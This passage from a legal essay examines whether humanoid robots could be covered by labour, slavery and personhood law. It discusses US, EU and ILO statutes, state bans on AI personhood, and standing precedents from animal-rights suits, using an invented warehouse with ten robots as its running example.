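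"Person" here can't simply mean legal person. Companies are legal persons, but owning shares in one doesn't make someone a slaveholder. The reading would also be too narrow, because a government could evade the treaty by declaring that its slaves were not persons. That would defeat a treaty meant to end slavery in fact as well as in law, as the international lawyer Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, when discussing AI's present status as property, that Roman law denied slaves legal personhood.

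The word must therefore cover all human beings, whatever their legal status, and probably covers nothing else. A US court similarly held, in a case about captive orcas, that the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery protects only humans. If a court ever faced a being like Emma, it would have some reason to extend the word to a mind so like a human's, but it has no such reason to extend it to Atlas or Digit.

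### Who can enforce these laws

All these laws have enforcers, but none of them can act for a robot under the present wording.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Wording that excludes robots |
|---|---|---|
| US wage act | employees; the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes the Wage and Hour Division | "individual" |
| US bargaining act | the National Labor Relations Board, once its General Counsel issues a complaint | "employee", understood as an individual |
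| EU test of a worker | labour inspectorates and courts in each country; the ECJ interprets EU law when courts ask it to | "person" and "remuneration" |
| Forced Labour Convention | national authorities; the ILO's supervisory bodies monitor governments | "any person" and "menace of any penalty" |
| Slavery Convention | national prosecutors; states can take disputes to the International Court of Justice | "a person" |

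The US Fair Labor Standards Act would need the smallest change. An employee who joins a lawsuit for unpaid wages has to consent in writing, which present robots can't meaningfully do, but the Secretary of Labor can sue without the employee's consent. If Congress added robots to the definition of an employee, the Secretary could claim wages for a robot that had never complained. Congress would then have to decide who should hold the money, since a robot that is property can't own anything. The Act already lets a parent or guardian challenge the special low wage that some workers with disabilities receive. This could be a model for representing robots, but at present it helps only those who are already employees.

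Amending the bargaining act would give robots less certain protection, because one official, the Board's General Counsel, has the final say on whether to issue a complaint and could decline to take up a robot's case.

The ECJ said in *Martinez Sala* that EU law has no single definition of a worker and that the meaning varies with the area of law. So a ruling that extended free movement to robots, however unlikely, would not automatically entitle them to equal pay or a national minimum wage.

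The treaties would be harder to change. The ILO is the UN agency for labour, and its Committee of Experts examines governments' reports on how they apply its conventions. A union can also file a formal complaint, called a representation, against a government that fails to observe a convention it has ratified. The ILO can use these procedures to put pressure on governments, but not to give orders to employers. The *Forced Labour Convention* requires states to make forced labour a crime, and this duty remained after a 2014 protocol removed most of the original articles. The US had not ratified the convention as of 2022, according to Kiwix's *Forced Labour Convention*. Extending the convention to robots would probably take another protocol, which would bind only the states that ratified it. The definition of slavery also appears in a 1956 convention and in the statute of the International Criminal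 Court, so states would have to amend three texts to change it.

These laws do little for the sixteen people who lost their work in the warehouse, because the firm let their contracts expire and may owe them nothing further. The US Fair Labor Standards Act contains one rule against replacing people with cheaper labour. An employer may pay someone under 20 as little as $4.25 an hour for the first 90 days, but may not displace existing employees to hire at that rate. The Act has no such rule for machines, which receive no wage, but Congress could add one without classifying machines as employees.

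### Proposals to make robots employees

Some scholars expect the definition of an employee to change. In *Metamorphoses of Labor Law Subjects in AI-driven World*, Tomashevski and Filipova (2026) predict that "digital employees", including intelligent robots, will gradually displace human ones. They think AI with human-level general abilities may emerge within five years, and that legislators may then need to give robots the legal status of an employee or even an employer. They point out that the law already treats things as persons through legal fictions.

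Tomashevski and Filipova's forecast is mainly about how much work machines will do, which is a weak reason to call the machines employees. Congress gave US employees bargaining rights partly because they were in a weaker position than the companies they dealt with. A more capable robot is more useful to its owner, but that doesn't give it anything to bargain for. Scholars who want labour rights for working animals are at least arguing for creatures that can suffer. Recent European legislation has also been limited to humans. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers platforms that organise "work performed by individuals in return for payment", a phrase Tomashevski and Filipova themselves quote.

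*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that an AI agent can't enter an employment contract because it is not a legal person. The paper proposes an "Agent Workforce Mandate" to serve some of the contract's functions. It would set out what the agent may do, when it must refer a decision upwards and how its operator may shut it down. The people or companies responsible for the agent would sign the mandate. The agent would not be a party and would receive no wage. If the warehouse firm signed a mandate for each robot, an injured employee could trace the robot's action to a registered person or company.

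## Laws that grant or deny legal status to robots

Most labour statutes leave courts to work out a robot's status from words such as "individual", but some lawmakers have addressed the question directly. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most advanced robots legal persons, and since 2022 at least four US states have ruled that out. Supporters of both approaches worried that nobody would pay when a machine injured someone. The wording lawmakers chose affects what protection a robot could ever have, although neither debate was mainly about the work robots do.

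### Convenience and moral worth

*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reason for making something a legal person, instrumental and inherent. The instrumental reason is convenience. For example, a company's contracts and debts stay in its own name even when its shareholders change. The inherent reason is moral worth. On this view, the law should recognise human beings because they matter, and it was wrong to treat slaves as property. Both reasons can apply to the same case. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with human guardians, and Chesterman sees this as a useful fiction that protects something people value for its own sake.

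Chesterman, who teaches law in Singapore, concludes that most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Convenience doesn't require personhood, because software already makes trades for companies, and the law binds the user to them just as it binds a writer to a slip of the pen. To qualify on the basis of moral worth, in his view, a machine would have to demonstrably experience the world, feel obligation and be able to explain why it acts as it does. This test seems too strict, since a newborn baby would fail the last two parts. Chesterman himself reports a similar objection to court rulings that denied chimpanzees personhood because they bear no duties.

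Legal status granted for convenience does not necessarily protect its holder. A company is a legal person, but its shareholders can sell it or wind it up. Lawmakers could likewise make a humanoid robot a legal person so that accident victims could sue it, and whoever controlled the robot could still work it 18 hours a day.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a "specific legal status for robots". The most advanced robots would be "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Parliament's reason was practical. If a robot that learns injures somebody in a way that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault.

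The non-binding resolution listed the new status as a long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Chesterman calls the resolution a publicity stunt, and says the same of Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot that was essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. That description seems right about Sophia but harsh on the Parliament, which was trying to solve a real problem.

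In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal status. They thought the idea exaggerated what robots can do. They also argued that a status modelled on human personhood would give robots human rights, including a right to be paid, while one modelled on companies would need human beings to direct the robot.

The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's 2024 AI Act places its duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, and contains nothing about electronic persons. A revised EU directive on product liability deals with part of the original problem more simply, by counting software as a product. Someone injured by a defective program in a robot sold after 9 December 2026 will be able to claim from the manufacturer without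 proving that anyone was careless.

Bryson made the best-known objection to electronic persons in 2017, with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They argued that a robot person could be liable for harm but have no means to pay for it. Suppose a robot in the invented warehouse drops a tote on one of the four remaining employees, and her losses come to $300,000. If the robot alone is liable, she has a claim against something with no money. Even if the law let the robot own itself, she could collect at most the resale value of a machine that costs about $200,000 new.

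If a robot were a legal person with no assets to pay damages, lawmakers could require its maker to insure it. But the insurer could compensate an injured employee just as well if the robot were property. Paying the robot a wage to build up a fund for accident victims would amount to paying an insurance premium, and the robot would get no benefit from it.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply only to robots. A maker can already limit its liability by putting its robots into a subsidiary that owns little else. Courts sometimes hold the owners of such a company liable, known as piercing the corporate veil, but usually only in cases of fraud or injustice. A law denying robots legal personhood would still let makers use these subsidiaries.

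### What the state bans forbid

Idaho passed the first state ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022 and North Dakota followed in 2023, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Idaho's short statute denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" to exclude much the same things.

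The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals, and any other living thing that isn't human. The list does not include companies, but it covers humanoid robots as artificial intelligence and probably also as inanimate objects.

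The statute defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". The second part of this definition rules out electronic persons, because it stops a robot from getting even the status of a company. The ban applies to courts, the legislature, local councils, and state or local bodies that make rules or decide cases.

Robots were not the main reason for this list. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a Senate committee that personhood for nonhumans was "really quite a big issue" and referred to efforts to win it for an elephant in New York. Some Utahns had also hoped to win rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then copied the eleven categories, according to Rost. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

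Tennessee's ban, the most recent, applies only to machines. It became law in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors' announcement, the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. The original bill would also have excluded machines from the legal meanings of "life" and "natural person". According to the bill summary on LegiList, senators reduced it to a statement that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or "any type of machine", a phrase that covers a humanoid's body whatever program runs it.

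### Stopping companies from blaming the machine

Sponsors of the newer bills mostly give liability as their reason. Cody Maynard, the Republican behind Oklahoma's HB 3546, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he wants to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto the AI, and gave the example of a self-driving car crash. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican sponsor of Ohio's HB 469, likewise said in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* that he wants the human to be liable for any misconduct.

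Four of these bills had got no further than this by early December 2026:

- Ohio's HB 469 is still in the House technology committee, which Claggett himself chairs. He said in November that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December.
- Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the bill does not appear to have become law. Most of the state's AI bills stalled that session, as Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, reports.
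- Missouri senators heard testimony in March on a bill from Mike Moon, a Republican, that would declare AI nonsentient and make owners or users responsible for harm. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that its unclear definitions would invite lawsuits, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The bill does not appear to have passed before the session ended in May.
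- Kentucky has only a request for a bill, which legislators could take up in 2027. It comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports. Her concern is criminals who blame an AI system for what they did with it, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

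Ohio's bill shows how hard it is to assign blame when the machine can't be held liable. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. The warehouse firm would therefore have an owner's duties even though it only rents its robots. In *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, a budget analysis for the legislature, Meeker (2025) expects the bill to clarify liability somewhat and so make cases easier for the courts.

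The same definition could also apply to the hidden operator abroad. The bill holds the owner or user "who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, and the operator directs a robot whenever it gets stuck. The bill is meant to stop companies from blaming machines, but if a tote falls while he is moving the robot's arms, the companies could use it to blame him, one of the worst-paid people involved. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes, but his employer is a subcontractor of the maker and may have little money.

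The bill doesn't fully prevent companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability either. To hold a parent company liable, an injured person would have to prove that it deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary, used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the risky decisions while using other companies as a shield. A separate clause forbids companies to use their general exemptions from liability to evade responsibility for direct harm, but someone hurt in a warehouse would still find it hard to prove any of this without internal documents.

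California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is a narrower way to stop companies from shifting blame to AI. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm had another cause or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law doesn't define persons or declare anything nonsentient.

AB 316 seems better than a personhood ban for making companies pay. A personhood ban only prevents the argument that the robot itself is liable, which courts already have little reason to accept because robots are property. A maker is much more likely to argue that its robot learned the dangerous behaviour on its own, and AB 316 rules out that defence. This matters to the injured warehouse employee because in most US states she would claim workers' compensation from her employer and could sue only outsiders, such as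 the maker. AB 316 would also keep working if legislators later made some robots legal persons.

Claggett said in WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) that his bill would also prevent AI systems from being employees or employers in Ohio. The text as introduced has sections on marriage, company office and property but none on employment. Excluding AI from the meaning of "person" might have the effect he described under some labour laws, but under others that would depend on how they define an employee.

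### Whether a ban would block a cruelty law for robots

Utah bars both animals and AI from legal personhood, but it still punishes cruelty to animals. It can do so because a cruelty law only puts a duty on people. If robots became sentient, the legislature could fine warehouses for running them without pause, and let state inspectors enforce the fine, without making any robot a legal person.

It is less clear whether a robot could have a right of its own, such as a right to rest that a guardian could enforce in court. Utah lets people leave money in trust for a pet, which is a useful precedent. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the campaign group behind the New York elephant case, argues in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025) that anything with even one legal right is a legal person, and that pets with trusts are therefore already persons. If so, the 2024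 ban may have made those trusts unenforceable, and it would also stop a court from recognising a robot's right to rest.

The statute can also be read more narrowly, with personhood meaning the general set of rights and obligations that an individual or a company has. A pet's claim to have money spent on its care falls far short of that, and so would a robot's right to an hour's pause. This reading seems better, because the broader one implies that legislators damaged pet trusts without mentioning them. Even if the broader reading is right, a later legislature could pass a robot welfare law and exempt it from the ban. Cities and state agencies could not do this, because the ban applies to them and they cannot change it.

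A declaration that robots are nonsentient would be a bigger obstacle to protecting them than a ban on personhood. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". If Ohio later made it an offence to cause a robot to suffer, a warehouse operator could argue that no robot can suffer under state law, and a prosecutor might be unable to use even good scientific evidence that one had. Legislators would first have to repeal or override the declaration.

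Even this would not rule out measures that don't depend on what robots feel, such as a limit on their working hours to protect human jobs. Chesterman notes that lawmakers could also ban the wanton destruction of social robots (robots built to interact with people) to spare human feelings.

### An expiry date for the bans

Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects that legislators are writing into law a certainty about AI consciousness that science does not support. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills he discusses distinguishes today's systems from later ones. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor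 of Ohio's bill replied that humans bear God's image.

Rost proposes a sunset clause, under which a ban would lapse after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. At a minimum, he wants legislators to have to review the ban if a body such as the US National Academies found that the evidence had materially changed. He points to the United Kingdom, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops.

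His case is strong against Ohio's and Missouri's declarations that AI is nonsentient, but weaker against a plain ban on personhood, which makes no claim about what robots feel. Ending a ban would also do little by itself. If Utah's lapsed, robots there would still be property unless a court or legislature changed that. The scientific trigger looks more useful, since robots can't vote and few legislators would otherwise have a reason to reopen the question.

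Rost also fears that oversight bodies will treat the science as settled. He compares the bans to a 1996 US law that barred a federal health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. That law didn't prohibit research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes, because the AI bills place no conditions on research money.

### The lawsuit against Utah's ban

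Utah's lawyers have argued in court that a later legislature can amend or repeal the state's personhood ban, although Rost says such laws close the question permanently. The lawyers were responding to a suit that the Nonhuman Rights Project and a Utah lawyer, Joel Ban, filed in January 2025. The plaintiffs want a state court in Salt Lake City to declare the ban unconstitutional, but are not asking it to make any animal, river or robot a person.

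The Nonhuman Rights Project's complaint (2025) relied on four clauses of Utah's constitution, including the one that separates the powers of the legislature and the courts. Judges develop the common law, the body of rules that comes from past rulings instead of statutes. In *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the group's lawyer Davis says the legislature can't dictate how judges rule on personhood, now or in future generations.

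The state asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2025. Its motion, the Utah Attorney General's Office's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), cites a Utah Supreme Court decision that lets the legislature reverse common-law rulings. The state seems to have the better argument on this point, since any statute that replaces a judge-made rule tells courts how to decide later cases. The motion also lists the consequences the state expects from making animals persons, including the closure of zoos and an end to the use of animals for labour.

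Much of the dispute is about standing. A plaintiff in Utah normally has to show a personal injury, and the group did not claim one. It relied instead on an exception for matters of great public importance. The state replied that a new statute would abolish this exception from 7 May 2025, and that other people were better placed to sue, such as relatives disputing a pet trust. The state also saw no public demand for such cases.

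The Nonhuman Rights Project answered that the new statute couldn't apply to a case already under way and covers private claims, not challenges to a law's constitutionality. The group also cited a Utah Supreme Court ruling that a plaintiff need only be an appropriate party, not the most appropriate one. On public interest, it quoted Brooks's own remark about "quite a big issue". These are good arguments under the law as it stood when the group sued. Rost described the case as still pending in June 2026.

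The state's point about better-placed plaintiffs is much less convincing for robots than for pets. A disputed will could easily bring a cat's trust before a judge, but it is hard to think of anyone with a similar stake in a robot's status, except perhaps an owner who wanted to leave it money. A company using the robot would usually want to keep the ban. The state points out that the ban has no enforcement provision, but it hardly needs one, because a company facing a claim on a robot's behalf could cite the statute in its defence.

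## Court rulings on who may sue for a non-human

The state argues that the plaintiffs in the Utah suit have no standing, so the suit could fail without a judge deciding whether the ban is constitutional. Many American lawsuits on behalf of animals have faced similar problems, and they are the best guide to how a court would treat a lawsuit on behalf of a humanoid robot.

### What a plaintiff has to show

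Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have a concrete injury of its own, which is traceable to the defendant's conduct and which a favourable ruling would be likely to remedy. The warehouse employee hit by a falling tote meets this test easily, because a machine that the defendants supplied or used injured her and damages would cover her medical bills. A stranger who was upset by reading about the accident could not sue.

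The plaintiff also needs a law that entitles her to sue, a requirement courts call statutory standing. Congress can give that right to anyone who meets Article III's requirements, but it can't waive those requirements.

Someone who can't conduct a case, such as a child, may have a next friend, who sues in that person's name without becoming a party. The next friend must explain why the plaintiff can't appear and be truly dedicated to the plaintiff's interests. Some courts also require a significant relationship between the two, partly to keep out campaigners who would use someone else's case for their own ends.

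An organisation can sue in its own name if it has suffered an injury, or on behalf of members who could have sued individually. A union could therefore sue over injuries to the four remaining employees. Disapproval doesn't count as an injury. *Can We Stand for It?* (Burke, 2004) describes a suit over circus elephants in which the judge accepted that the cruelty was undisputed. The welfare groups still lost at first instance because they had only observed the cruelty. An appeals court later revived the claim of one plaintiff, a former circus worker who had grown attached to the elephants, but he lost after a trial.

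### Five orcas and the ban on slavery

The closest precedent on whether unpaid non-human labour counts as slavery is *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc* (2012), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of California. In October 2011, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and five individuals sued as next friends of Tilikum, Katina, Corky, Kasatka and Ulises, orcas that SeaWorld kept in Orlando and San Diego. According to the complaint, the orcas had been captured off British Columbia and Iceland, and SeaWorld held them in concrete tanks and had them perform tricks while it made millions of dollars. PETA asked the court to declare that this violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which has banned slavery and involuntary servitude since 1865, except as punishment for a crime.

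The complaint gave seven reasons for calling the orcas slaves:

- SeaWorld held them captive, physically and psychologically.
- They had no means of escape.
- They were separated from their homes and families.
- They couldn't behave naturally or choose how to live.
- They were subject to SeaWorld's will.
- Their conditions were unnatural, stressful and inadequate.
- SeaWorld bred them by artificial insemination and sperm collection.

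This list does not include unpaid work, although elsewhere the complaint mentions the tricks and the profits. A warehouse robot also can't escape and is wholly subject to its users' will. But the orcas had a better claim to be slaves than any present robot would have, because a robot has not been taken from a family and has no natural behaviour to be deprived of.

In February 2012, Judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed PETA's Thirteenth Amendment suit on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas. PETA accepted that no court had applied the amendment to non-persons, and Miller found nothing in its wording or history to support doing so. He cited an 1864 dictionary that defined slavery as the subjection of one person to another's will, the Supreme Court's 1872 statement that "involuntary" servitude could apply only to human beings, and the Emancipation Proclamation, which freed "persons held as slaves". He also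 relied on the amendment's exception for criminal punishment, since only persons can be convicted.

PETA's side replied that courts had extended other constitutional rights as society changed, for example when they ended school segregation. Miller answered that phrases such as "equal protection" express general ideas whose application changes over time, whereas the Thirteenth Amendment was aimed at a single institution, slavery. Because the amendment protected only humans, it could not give the orcas a remedy, so they had no standing. Their next friends therefore had no right to enforce on their behalf, and a better-qualified next friend would also have lost.

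Miller's historical argument is strong, but his point about convictions is weak, because courts can also convict companies, and nobody thinks the amendment protects companies from slavery. He also used "persons" and "humans" almost interchangeably. The difference between the two didn't matter for orcas, but it would for a being like Bradley and Saad's Emma, whom Miller had no reason to consider.

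Prosin reports in *On the dismissal of PETA's SeaWorld slavery lawsuit* that PETA let the deadline for an appeal pass, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Her organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, had called the suit premature and criticised PETA for opposing the argument that an orca is a legal person instead of trying to prove it.

### Whales, a monkey and the role of Congress

Miller was interpreting the Constitution, which Congress can't change by an ordinary statute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already considered what Congress could do for animals by statute. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004, reproduced on FindLaw), the only plaintiff was "the Cetacean Community", a name a self-appointed lawyer had given to all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The lawyer wanted the government to review the Navy's wartime use of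 powerful sonar, which he said damaged the animals' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating.

The court found that nothing in Article III prevents Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. Companies, ships and infants can all be plaintiffs, though none can instruct a lawyer unaided. But Congress had not authorised such a suit by animals in any of the four statutes the lawyer relied on. The *Endangered Species Act*, for example, lets "any person" sue to protect endangered animals, but its definition of a person does not include animals. Calling the whales an association did not give them the right to sue either, because an association can sue for its members only if they could have sued in their own right.

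In 1988 the same court had written that an endangered Hawaiian bird "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". The judges now dismissed that remark as a rhetorical flourish. Human plaintiffs in the earlier case had undisputed standing, so the court had not needed to decide whether the bird had standing too.

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied these principles to a claim for money. Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, had allegedly photographed himself with a camera wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published the pictures in a book, and PETA sued him for infringing the monkey's copyright.

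In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a copyright suit PETA brought on behalf of a macaque named Naruto, the Ninth Circuit majority ruled that nobody can sue in federal court as an animal's next friend unless Congress expressly allows it. PETA would have failed anyway, because it had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. The majority held that Naruto nevertheless had constitutional standing, because he had allegedly lost money and the court was bound by *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), an earlier case about whales and other marine mammals. The majority thought that case was wrongly decided and urged the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it. Naruto lost because nothing in the *Copyright Act* plainly allows animals to sue.

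Judge N. Randy Smith agreed that Naruto should lose, but thought the case should have ended as soon as PETA failed to qualify as next friend. He objected that a group could otherwise sue for any animal or "object" and attribute its own aims to it. He also had "grave doubts" that a statute creating next friends for animals would satisfy Article III, because no historical practice supported it. The majority left open the possibility that Congress could pass such a statute.

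PETA's conduct partly supported Smith's worry. After the hearing, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting macaque habitat. PETA and the defendants then asked the court to drop the appeal and set aside the lower court's ruling, though Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges ruled anyway and suggested that PETA had treated Naruto as a pawn. A union or campaign group that sued for a robot could face the same suspicion.

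### Elephants in New York and Colorado

The Nonhuman Rights Project has instead used the writ of habeas corpus, by which a court examines whether a detention is lawful. In 2018 it sought a writ to move Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977, to a sanctuary. The group did not allege that the zoo had broken any animal welfare law.

In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals refused, by five votes to two, to grant a writ of habeas corpus for Happy, an elephant (King, 2022, *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*). The majority held that the writ protects humans because they are human, however intelligent another species may be. They added that legal personhood often goes with the capacity to bear duties, which elephants lack. They also feared the consequences for farming, medical research, pets and "the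 enlistment of animals in other forms of work". They said any change should be left to the legislature.

The duties argument has the same problem with newborn babies as Chesterman's test for personhood, and the majority tried to avoid it by comparing whole species. A robot might meet a duties requirement better than an elephant, since engineers can build one to follow legal rules, but it would have no money to pay damages if it broke them.

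Judge Rowan Wilson dissented. He pointed out that judges had used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, so ownership could not bar its use. He would have sent the case back for a hearing to weigh the value of confining Happy, to her, the zoo and society, against the value of releasing her. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented. She thought an autonomous being of any species should be able to challenge unjust captivity.

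Wilson's and Rivera's reasoning would give a robot only limited help. Wilson thought the zoo had little to lose, since it was already ending its elephant programme, but a warehouse firm would have a large commercial interest in keeping its robots. He also said that domestic animals couldn't make the same case as Happy, because generations of breeding had suited them to living with people. A robot designed for warehouses resembles a domestic animal more than a wild elephant. Rivera's test is more promising, because an autonomous robot could meet it without having lost a life in the wild. But she was describing captivity that serves no purpose except to degrade life, and a warehouse robot would be kept to carry totes.

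In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar petition for five elderly African elephants. The January decision was 6 to 0, with one justice not taking part. Colorado's habeas statute covers "any person", and the court concluded that legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. The elephants therefore had no legally protected interest and no standing.

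The trial judge also refused to accept the Nonhuman Rights Project as next friend because it hadn't shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. The justices did not review this finding, which could be a serious problem for robots. If courts took the same approach to them, they might prefer the company accused of mistreating a robot as the judge of its interests. The trial judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but this didn't help them because the zoo was holding them lawfully.

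The group's director told the ABA Journal, in *Elephants don't have standing to sue to leave the zoo*, that every state has its own law and that early losses are to be expected. But the New York and Colorado judges both left the question to legislators, and legislators elsewhere have already answered it.

### A river with guardians and a lagoon that anyone can defend

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* and created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in its name. Two people hold the office. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. They don't have to prove that the river can suffer or that they are its friends, but they must act in its interests. They are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

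NZ Herald reports that the guardians' early work included dealing with the removal of powerlines over the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. Their power is limited because Parliament gave the river the parts of its bed that the government had owned but generally left existing private property rights alone. A robot law with the same exception would be of little use, because the robot is private property.

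Spain's Law 19/2022 made the Mar Menor, a polluted coastal lagoon, and its drainage basin a legal person, and lets any person or organisation go to court to defend the lagoon (BOE, 2022). Opponents argued that legal personhood gave a natural feature a dignity that belongs to human beings, but Spain's constitutional court upheld the law in November 2024 (Tribunal Constitucional, 2024). According to *Mar Menor Lagoon as a Subject of Rights* (Rigobello and Dueñas Castrillo, 2025), the lagoon was the first natural entity in Europe to receive rights.

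The lagoon also has official guardians, whose work is organised by a royal decree (BOE, 2025). The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025), which is critical of the law, thinks it essentially consists of these guardian bodies and the open right to sue. Those parts matter most for enforcement because the guardians have a duty to act, and anyone else can go to court if they do nothing.

Congress could not simply copy the Spanish rule. The Endangered Species Act already allows "any person" to sue, but Burke notes that the Supreme Court still requires those plaintiffs to have an injury of their own. She proposes letting the protected animals sue instead, since they are the ones harmed. The injury requirement comes from Article III, which doesn't bind state courts, so a state legislature would have more freedom to let anyone sue there.

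### A suit for one robot

Suppose the invented warehouse is in California and a welfare group sues in federal court on behalf of one of the ten robots. The group says that working 18 hours a day causes the robot pain, and it asks for nightly rest and back pay.

| Hurdle | Position today | Single change that would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A right that covers robots | Fails: the slavery ban protects humans, and wage law protects individuals | A statute requiring firms to rest and pay robots |
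| Injury: lost pay | Fails: the robot can't own money | A right for robots to own what they earn |
| Injury: pain | Probably fails: nobody has shown that the robot feels any | None, because Congress can't waive Article III |
| Causation | Passes: the firm sets the hours | None needed |
| Remedy | Partly passes: a judge could order a rest but couldn't pay wages to property | A trust to hold the robot's money |
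| Entitlement to sue | Fails: no statute plainly lets a robot sue | A clause authorising suits in a robot's name |
| Representative | Fails: the federal rule on next friends covers only minors and "incompetent" persons | A clause naming who may act for the robot |

The claim for pay could satisfy Article III's injury requirement without any proof of sentience. A company feels nothing but is still injured when a customer doesn't pay. If Congress gave robots a right to own wages, withholding those wages would be the same kind of injury. The claim about pain is harder because judges considering whether to dismiss a case generally assume that plausible factual allegations are true. An orca's distress is plausible, but a judge might not find it plausible that a robot carrying totes is in distress.

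Choosing a representative would also be difficult. One of the four remaining employees sees the robot every day, and the operator abroad has often moved its arms, so both have a closer relationship with it than a welfare group does. But the employee might want the firm to get rid of it, and the operator might lose work if the robot rested. A clause naming an independent guardian would avoid these conflicts, although Smith's doubts about next friends for animals would probably apply to such a guardian too.

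Letting people sue for themselves would be simpler than making a robot a plaintiff. Congress could limit robots to eight hours a day and allow anyone harmed by a breach to enforce the limit. The sixteen people who lost their work would still have to show that a ruling was likely to help them. At eight hours a day, the ten robots would do less than half of their present work. The firm might rehire people to do the rest, but it might instead rent thirteen more robots. The four employees would have a better case if the long robot shifts made their own work more dangerous.

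### Disputed feelings, copies and trained speech

Nobody in the elephant cases seriously denied that elephants can suffer. In a robot's case, whether it can suffer would probably be the main dispute, and the maker would hold much of the best evidence, including the software and training records.

The plaintiff's identity might also be unclear if the ten robots shared one controlling system or ran copies of one program. If the suit names a particular body, the maker can move the program to another machine, but a suit that names the program may have thousands of plaintiffs in other warehouses. The maker could also install an update during the case and argue that the robot that sued no longer exists. Smith warned that a judgment won or lost by the wrong representative could permanently bind the real plaintiff. If the robots run copies of one program, a badly argued case might be used against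 all of them.

Smith also complained that nobody can find out whether a monkey wants to own a copyright. A robot could answer such a question, but its maker can train it to say that it likes working nights, as OpenMind could with Emma, and a welfare group with its own copy could train that copy to ask for rest. In the warehouse, the robot's words might come from its operator.

Fluent speech could also count against a robot under the test for next friends, which requires that the plaintiff be unable to conduct the case alone. A judge might take the robot's fluency as evidence that it needed no next friend. If the judge instead attributed its words to training, the judge would let somebody speak for it, but that person would have no reliable way to learn what the robot wanted.

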